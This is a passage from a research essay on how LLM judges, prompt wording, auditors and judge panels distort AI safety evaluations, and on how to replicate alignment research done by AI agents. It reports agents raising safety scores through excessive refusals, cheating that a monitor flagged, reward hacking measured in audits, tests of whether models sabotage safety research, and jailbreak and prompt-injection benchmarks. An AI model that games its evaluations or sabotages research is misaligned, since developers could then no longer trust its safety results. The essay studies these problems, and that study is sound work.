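All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Under half of the prompts, the judge had to assess each claim in a response separately, and under the other half it had to give one overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts described the judge as a safety expert and others did not. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of these four types. The table shows the percentage of responses that the judge classed as harmful under four of the prompts.

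| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert, wording 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Claim by claim, expert, wording 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Overall, expert, wording 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall, no expert, wording 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The first two rows are prompts of the same type, and rewording alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by 20.1 points (before rounding). Averaged over the six models, the largest shift within one prompt type was 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 across all 12 prompts, so wording mattered more than the differences in design.

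GLM-5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet in the third row and less safe in the others. The gap in the third row comes from about seven responses, which is well within sampling error. But across all 12 prompts, the gap ranged from 1.8 points in GLM-5's favour to 7.2 in Sonnet's, so one team could report a clear lead and another no difference. The target models and the judge all ran at temperature zero, so a rerun would largely reproduce the ranking a given prompt produced. Sonnet also graded its own responses, which could affect its rank but can't explain why DeepSeek V3's rate nearly tripled.

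Some results were stable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. Rates changed by at most 5.4 points in six of the seven request categories, but by 39.6 points for copyright. The large change for copyright makes sense, because a definition about actionable information is little help in classifying a paraphrase of a protected text. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 points of the 12-point change in the six models' average rate. The smaller changes still matter where harmful responses are rare. The average rate on chemical and biological requests was 5.5%, and it changed by 4.3 points.

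Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which prompt is right. Zhang also tried three judge models, but assigned all the third wordings to GLM-5. Those wordings raised the rates even when Sonnet was the judge, so GLM-5 may seem strict partly because of its prompts.

### Rerunning a judge and rewording its prompt

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, compared a rerun directly with a rewording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of the instructions, and repeated the identical prompts to measure noise. The effect of wording is then

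wording effect = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats

Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated all its ratings when given the same instructions again, but only 66.8% of them when the instructions were reworded. Claude Haiku's agreement fell from 99.8% to 79.2%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7's from 91.6% to 73.6%. On average, agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points for rating coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better reply and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the study's two-point threshold once the analysis allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer.

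The comparison assumes that both wordings ask for the same thing, but nobody independent checked this for the current version. The assumption was false in an earlier version, which the researchers withdrew. One wording in that version reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge seem more sensitive to wording than it was. Yagubyan argues that "the judge" should mean the pair of model and prompt, which would at least make such faults easier to trace.

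### One intervention, two judges

Changing the judge model can change the measured size of an effect even when the rubric stays the same. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested an instruction meant to stop models from giving overconfident medical answers. The instruction told the models to list the available and missing evidence, and to avoid a firm diagnosis if they lacked information. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 cases with and without the instruction.

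The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, classed 592 of the 1,200 ordinary answers as unsafe, compared with 296 of the 1,200 given under the instruction, a benefit of 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 27.7). Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers with the same rubric, and its grades gave a benefit of 13.1 points, far below that interval.

Afrasyab also tested two rewordings of the instruction, which gave benefits of 29.4 and 28.1 points on a subset where the original gave 29.4. Five repeats with random sampling all showed a large benefit, but they used GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, so they could not reveal how much the result depended on that model.

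The difference in strictness between the judges varied by target model. The share of answers classed as unsafe was 54 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4-nano than with Sonnet for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. This uneven gap would distort a comparison of the two target models. In a further test with contradictory evidence, the instruction seemed to make Gemini less safe according to one judge and safer according to the other.

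Two clinicians who did not know the judges' verdicts reviewed answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could assess. Afrasyab discarded a third clinician's ratings of the disputed answers because they looked automatically generated. In a separate sample of 120 answers, balanced across models and prompts, most clinicians rated 6.7% unsafe, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4-nano. If half of that sample came from each prompt, the true benefit could be at most 13.4 points, a fall in unsafe answers from 13.4% to zero. This limit is rough because it rests on about eight unsafe answers.

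### Why judges can agree often and still report different scores

For yes-or-no verdicts, the difference between two judges' scores is

difference in scores = share that only judge 1 flags − share that only judge 2 flags

Two judges' disagreement rate is the share of answers that only the first flags plus the share that only the second flags. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the score, so the judges' overall rates differ most when every disagreement runs the same way. In the clinical study, the judges agreed on 67% of 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet flagged 15 that GPT-5.4-nano did not. Their overall rates were therefore 32 percentage points apart, close to the maximum of 33 that 67% agreement allows.

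Even with higher agreement, two judges can report very different rates of unsafe answers when such answers are rare. Suppose one judge flags 2% of answers, and another flags those and a further 5%. They agree on 95% of answers, but the second reports three and a half times as many unsafe ones. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges*, found that even the judges that agreed most closely with people gave scores up to 5 points away from human scores.

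Rare labels also make agreement easy to reach by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a benchmark of value alignment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.453. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that the same judges agreed 79.1% of the time with a reference answer and 92.6% without one. It attributes the increase to a prompt that narrowed the range of verdicts.

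In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess replies to two groups of requests. One group consisted of requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and the other concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives agreement on the English replies, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two judges.

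| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | 73.8%, −0.04 | 92.0%, 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95.5%, 0.90 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2%, 0.13 | 80.6%, 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4%, 0.19 | 53.8%, 0.03 |

Low values of alpha need careful interpretation, because a few disagreements can bring alpha close to zero when nearly every reply has the same label. That probably explains the 0.40 for refusals in the first group. The −0.04 for safety reflects a real disagreement, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 classed most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, and the other judges did not.

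### When the judge does not follow the definition

Writing a clearer definition of safety may not help, because judges may not follow it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on requests that people had labelled. Leaving the definition out of the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 0.02. They then changed the definition. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

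The judges adjusted more than twice as much when the prompt called the classes 1 and 2 and did not mention safety. This suggests that they could apply the new definitions, but that the word "safe" made them revert to what they had learned in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar problem with grading criteria for medical conversations. Reversing the meaning of a criterion should have reversed the judge's verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a selection by hand.

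Together with Zhang's results, these studies show that rewording a judge's instructions can change many verdicts even when the meaning stays the same, and that changing the meaning can have too little effect. Both can be true if wording matters most in ambiguous cases, such as copyright, and training matters most where the judge strongly favors one verdict. In the sycophancy experiment, the judge may therefore not apply the definition of caving, even if it is carefully written.

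Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked whether judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores on five criteria. The scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of this variance may be random noise, but a reader of the rubric would still learn little about how DeepSeek-R1-32B reached its verdicts.

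Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different answer style caused a judge to miss a larger share of the harmful answers in the same dataset, with increases of up to 24 percentage points. Training that changes a model's tone could therefore lower its measured rate of harm even if its answers remain just as harmful.

### Checking a judge against people

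Some judges agree well with human labels. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 and placed 27 in its top tier, using the kappa between people, 0.801, as its benchmark. But a good average can hide poor agreement on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users with signs of psychosis. A panel of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help and 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. A team studying only the second behaviour would have a much worse measurement than it would expect from the overall kappa.

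Labels can also correct a score. If people have labelled enough answers to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers (its detection rate) and good ones (its false-alarm rate), then

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the earlier judge that graded 10% of replies wrongly and reported 34% caving, this gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30, the correct figure.

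The correction fails if the judge's error rates change between conditions. In another of Afrasyab's samples, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe and 45% of the safe ones. Applying those rates to the 24.7% it flagged under the new instruction gives a true rate of −37%, which is impossible. That sample was chosen to include many risky cases, so its false-alarm rate did not apply to the main study. Correcting a comparison therefore requires labels from every model and condition in it.

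Correcting a judge's errors can require many trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Averaging over prompts

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five judge models with five equivalent wordings of the instructions for each grading task. Five runs of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89, but agreement across wordings averaged 0.40. People given the same set of wordings reached 0.80. Rewording changed the ranking of the four models being judged in many comparisons on a question-answering test, but in none on one set of dialogues.

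On the three datasets with public human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original wording's. If several wordings produce scores that match human scores about equally well but differ from one another, their errors are probably partly different, and averaging the scores should reduce them. Averaging raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the third.

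Accepting a verdict only when more than half of the wordings agreed raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.63. Some of that gain probably came from leaving out hard cases, because about 41% of the answers graded on a scale had no such majority. Using the average for those answers lowered the correlations to between 0.51 and 0.61. Subasic and colleagues did not test whether running the same prompt five times, with more random sampling, would help as much.

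### Panels of judges

A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. A standard approximation for how many independent votes it is worth is

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

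Those comparisons are slightly unfair to panels, because a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. On the first dataset, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so a team that picked one at random would on average have done worse than the panel. In the psychosis study, the panel's kappa of 0.74 almost matched the best judge's 0.75 and was well above the worst judge's 0.56.

Choosing the strongest model from each developer does not make the judges' errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on a general preference test, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, since judges that answered a mislabelled item correctly would all be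 marked wrong.

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's errors more independent. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was less accurate than the three leading models alone on the general test (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on a safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%), though that dataset had only 300 pairs.

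Correlated errors also distort significance tests. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons were significant when they counted every vote from a ten-judge panel as a separate observation, but not when they counted each item once.

A majority vote means little if the judges are applying different definitions, even if their errors are independent. On financial advice, the other judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study would mostly have outvoted Claude Haiku. But whether a model should give such advice at all depends on what the team means by safety, not on how many judges take each side.

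## Replication designs for alignment research run by AI

A person running alignment experiments might try a few training methods, while AI agents can try hundreds and keep the one that scores best. A flaw in the prompt template or the judge then affects which method they keep as well as how good it looks. A replication therefore has to vary the measures used to choose the method. If another model conducts the test, the replication also has to vary that model's instructions.

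### Undetected errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that research agents deliberately undermine their work. They argue that even honest agents could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe:

1. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
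3. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements. Agents trained on human feedback will make errors there that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, the developer may release the model before anyone finds them.

Choosing a template or a judge prompt can be one of these judgements, although it looks like routine coding. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks with a clear test of success contain many such choices. An agent that probes a model for weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret a transcript, and its code will still run if it decides badly.

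Agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than people's, partly because some will look unfamiliar. One example is an agent naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which lets the model under test infer what the test is for. If agents also invent the metric, its flaws will affect all later work that optimises it.

Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's mistakes, which makes their results hard to combine. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten studies each report a result that is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to about a million to one. If they all depend on the same judge, so that the last nine add no evidence to the first, the odds are four to one, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the model is unsafe.

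These are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often such errors occur in AI-run alignment research or compare the rate with that of human research.

### How a search selects artifacts

For a single method, a template effect is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A search that keeps the highest scorer changes this, because methods that happen to suit the template or the judge are more likely to win. If the sources of variation are independent and roughly normal, then on average

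share of the winner's lead due to one source = variance from that source / total variance

In an invented example, 150 methods differ in their true effect with a standard deviation of 3 points, and in how well they suit the template and judge with a standard deviation of 3 points. Chance adds error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winner will score about 2.64 × √(9 + 9 + 4) ≈ 12.4 points above the mean. About 5 of those points are real, 5 come from the template and judge, and 2 are luck. If the winner is rerun with new seeds, it will still score about 10 points above the mean on average, and half of that lead is an artifact of the template and judge.

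In a small experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw its prediction error for six models, while the researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Because the experiment had only one hidden model, it doesn't establish how often a search reduces the error on visible models without reducing it on hidden ones.

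*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) uses the term *inversion* for cases where the worse of two candidates gets the higher overall score by damaging something that matters. Any further check that uses the same score will pick the same wrong candidate. *AIRA_2* (2026) similarly argues that, for research agents in machine-learning competitions, even a perfect search would settle on solutions that exploit artifacts of the evaluation if the score were not trustworthy.

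Searches do not always overfit badly. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why validation results stay close to true performance in ordinary machine-learning research. But it defines true performance on the distribution that the validation data come from. New items with the same template and judge likewise come from the same distribution as the original ones, so a small gap between the two sets of results is no evidence against an artifact of the template or judge.

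### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues took more precautions than most, so their study is a good test case. Their agents proposed 1,601 training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get around a model's refusals). A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. The study measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, combined so that a method had to improve results on all of them.

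The researchers next tested the leading methods on a *held-out* benchmark, which the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. They then used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model, the *auditor*, invents a scenario and plays the user, and a judge grades the resulting conversation. The selected methods also did better in nearly all these audits. The methods still worked when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

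One team of agents optimised only for Open Prompt Injection, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the model got worse and the gap widened by 11.9%.

The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. But on benchmarks the agents had not seen, each team's winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the agents had therefore repeated an improvement that did not carry over to unseen benchmarks. The methods may still have taught the models to resist one kind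 of attack, so these results don't prove that the improvement was a template artifact. But it would have been wrong to claim that the methods reduce jailbreaks in general.

The agents could also raise these scores by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, although the check required 58%.

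Even with several benchmarks, the scores in one case seem to have ranked two methods in the opposite order from the audits. In an extra run on sycophancy, agents could train only methods that a judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary run's winner but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the same restriction produced a much safer method, so novelty was probably not the cause of the poor audit result.

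Chen and colleagues also audited four methods from different places in the rankings for each of two failures, deception and prompt injection. They used a ten-point scale on which lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners were therefore little or no safer than the methods near the middle. Selection for artifacts would produce this pattern, but so would small models reaching their limit, and four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

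### What the design rules out and what it leaves open

Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand to check that the labels were correct and that the test elicited the behaviour. When a benchmark's original judge was too slow to run, they substituted a stronger model and verified that it reproduced the original grading.

This inspection would catch a badly broken scorer but could easily miss a moderate fault. A judge that misgrades 5% of replies has a 28% chance of grading 25 replies without a mistake. The inspection also came before the search, so it couldn't show how the judge would grade the style of models trained later. The paper reports no rate of agreement between the judges and human labels, and it doesn't name the models that judged the benchmarks. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

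The design makes some artifacts unlikely. An effect of one benchmark's template can't explain an improvement on several benchmarks and a new one. The agents did not optimise the audit scores in the main experiments, so they can't have selected for the audit judge's biases unless the benchmark judges had the same ones. Self-preference in the narrow sense, where a judge gives higher scores to its own writing, is also unlikely, because the replies came from small open models and the rules banned training data written by Claude or any larger model.

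The held-out tests give weaker protection for two of the ten failures. The test for power seeking used new games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures, and the test for privacy used a new regulation from PrivaCI-Bench. The agents had optimised against other parts of both benchmarks, so an effect of the benchmarks' layout or scoring could carry over to the held-out tests. Chen and colleagues list a change of task format as part of the held-out test only for prompt injection and social bias.

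A style that many judges score highly, such as longer or more cautious replies, could raise the benchmark scores, the held-out score and the audit score together. Including a rule-based scorer in a set of benchmarks limits this risk, because a method that raises only the judges' scores gets no credit overall. Testing larger models doesn't reduce the risk much, because it changes the target model but not the measures.

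Selection also complicates the comparison with people. The agents' methods beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, so only the agents' results benefited from selection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selection can favour methods that scored well through noise, but it can equally favour methods that scored well because of the prompt template or the judge.

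In other runs, the agents optimised the audit score itself. When 12 agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B this way, their highest-scoring model reached 48.0 on a combined safety score, compared with 21.6 for the best model that passed every check. The 48.0 model failed the check for excessive refusals, as did 69 of the 73 rejected models. The researchers also checked for incoherent text, because a judge would rate it as harmless. Both checks worked because the researchers had anticipated these problems, but they would have had no check for an artifact they hadn't anticipated.

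In another such run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, close to the released model's 72%. But the search optimised for this measure, and Anthropic presumably did not optimise the released model for it as directly.

In an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible people choose the benchmark and write the rubric, and a fallible model often applies the rubric.

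### The auditor's instructions as a variable

An auditor writes its own questions, so its instructions serve as its template. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much these instructions matter. They gave Petri auditors either no extra material, a real codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark along with that benchmark's abstract. The table shows average scores for reward hacking on a scale of 1 to 10, with about 20 audits per cell. Reward hacking here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks.

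| Auditor | Target model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, one target model looks almost free of reward hacking or almost certain to show it, depending on what its auditor had read. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. When Slater and colleagues repeated the test with another group's description of reward hacking, the increase disappeared, but a set of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

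Giving the auditor extra material could also change how models ranked. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok scored 3.4. When the auditor had the codebase, DeepSeek fell to 4.1 and Grok rose to 5.0. The change in ranking could be due to chance, though chance probably doesn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. Three judges from different developers graded these audits with moderate agreement, and nobody checked their grades against human labels.

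Some auditors may build situations in which the target model really behaves worse, so a high score isn't necessarily an artifact. But no single column gives the model's general rate of reward hacking.

Changing a few sentences in a prompt can also affect different models differently. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. Their auditor's prompt originally included the line "Your ultimate goal as an auditor is to find misalignment". On ordinary research tasks, this line sometimes led the auditor to make a harmless request look suspicious, for example by turning a project on mathematics performance into one on solving pupils' homework for them.

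They removed that instruction and replaced the descriptions of misalignment with a statement that the task was benign. Refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Because they made both changes at once, the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

Souly and colleagues also show why someone should read the transcripts. Their judge flagged a small share of conversations as sabotage, but when people reviewed a sample of the flagged conversations, every one in the sample was a false alarm.

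A replication of Chen and colleagues' audits should therefore vary the auditor model and its instructions, and run each version of the auditor on both the trained and the untrained model. It can't compare the two models question by question, because the auditor's questions depend on each model's earlier answers.

### Human errors and cheap checks

Human researchers make these errors too. They designed the SycEval comparison, the probes that detected layout and the inflated measures of self-preference. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors.

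AI also makes it cheaper to look for these errors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving evaluation methods. Chen and colleagues report that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* reports a cost of $22 an hour for an earlier project, including model training. At these prices, a team has little reason to use only one prompt template.

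This reply is good where a check needs only more computation, but weaker where it needs independent judgement. If one model writes the original template, the ten alternatives and the judge prompt, all of them may share a feature that the model doesn't recognise as a choice. Having agents from other developers write some of the alternatives would help, although judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

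### A protocol in order of cost

We can use the sycophancy experiment from the beginning to show what each check costs. The team tested two models on 500 items, and the trained model stuck to the truth 15 percentage points more often. Suppose each reply costs 0.2 cents, each verdict 1 cent, and people's time $150 an hour. The original test used 1,000 replies and 1,000 verdicts, so it cost $12, as does each rerun. The team also had the judge compare the two models' replies in 500 pairs, always in the same order.

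| Step | Work in the example | Cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the exact prompts, code and replies | Upload the files | $0 | Anything that readers overlook |
| Swap positions | 500 more verdicts | $5 | Bias towards length or style, or any error in grading single replies |
| Vary the templates | 4 new templates, with 100 items for each model | $10 | Effects of a feature that all the templates share |
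| Change the judge's family | 2 judges from other developers regrade all 1,800 replies | $36 | Errors that all the judges share |
| Label a human sample | 2 people label 200 replies, at a minute each | $1,000 | Small judge errors, and faults in the questions |
| Build the missing condition | A day's work, 1,000 more replies and 3 judges | $1,230 | Confounds that nobody has thought of |
| Measure by another method | A week's work and 200 audits at $1 each | $6,200 | Errors common to both methods |

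The first four steps cost about $51, slightly more than four reruns. This excludes setup, which an agent could do for a few dollars. Adding the human labels brings the total to about $1,050, which would pay for 87 reruns, but none of those would check the judge.

If the prompts are published, other people can find a confound by reading them, though publication alone does not detect one. In an audit, the prompts to publish include everything the auditor received, and the templates to vary include the auditor's instructions.

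Switching to a judge from another model family can support one claim and weaken another. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a judge decided whether faults that an automated tool had found in a benchmark matched 24 faults that experts already knew about. Judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded the same 247 pairs and found exact matches for 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 faults. Including partial matches, the totals were 23, 24 and 23. The claim that the tool found nearly every fault at least in part therefore held with all three judges, but the number of exact matches depended on the judge.

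If the judge disagrees with people on a tenth of the replies, 100 human labels per model estimate the judge's effect on the gain to within about nine points either way, so an error that accounts for a third of the 15-point gain could go undetected. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels, which would cost $4,000.

If another method gives a different result, either method may be wrong, or both may be right about different situations.

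A team searching over 150 methods could include the first four steps in every method's score for at most about $7,600. This would make it harder for a method to win by suiting one template or one judge. But the search would then select for the templates and judges it used, so the final test would need different ones. Similarly, a held-out benchmark that has been used for selection can't also serve as the final test. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which method to audit, and then treated the audit as the real test.
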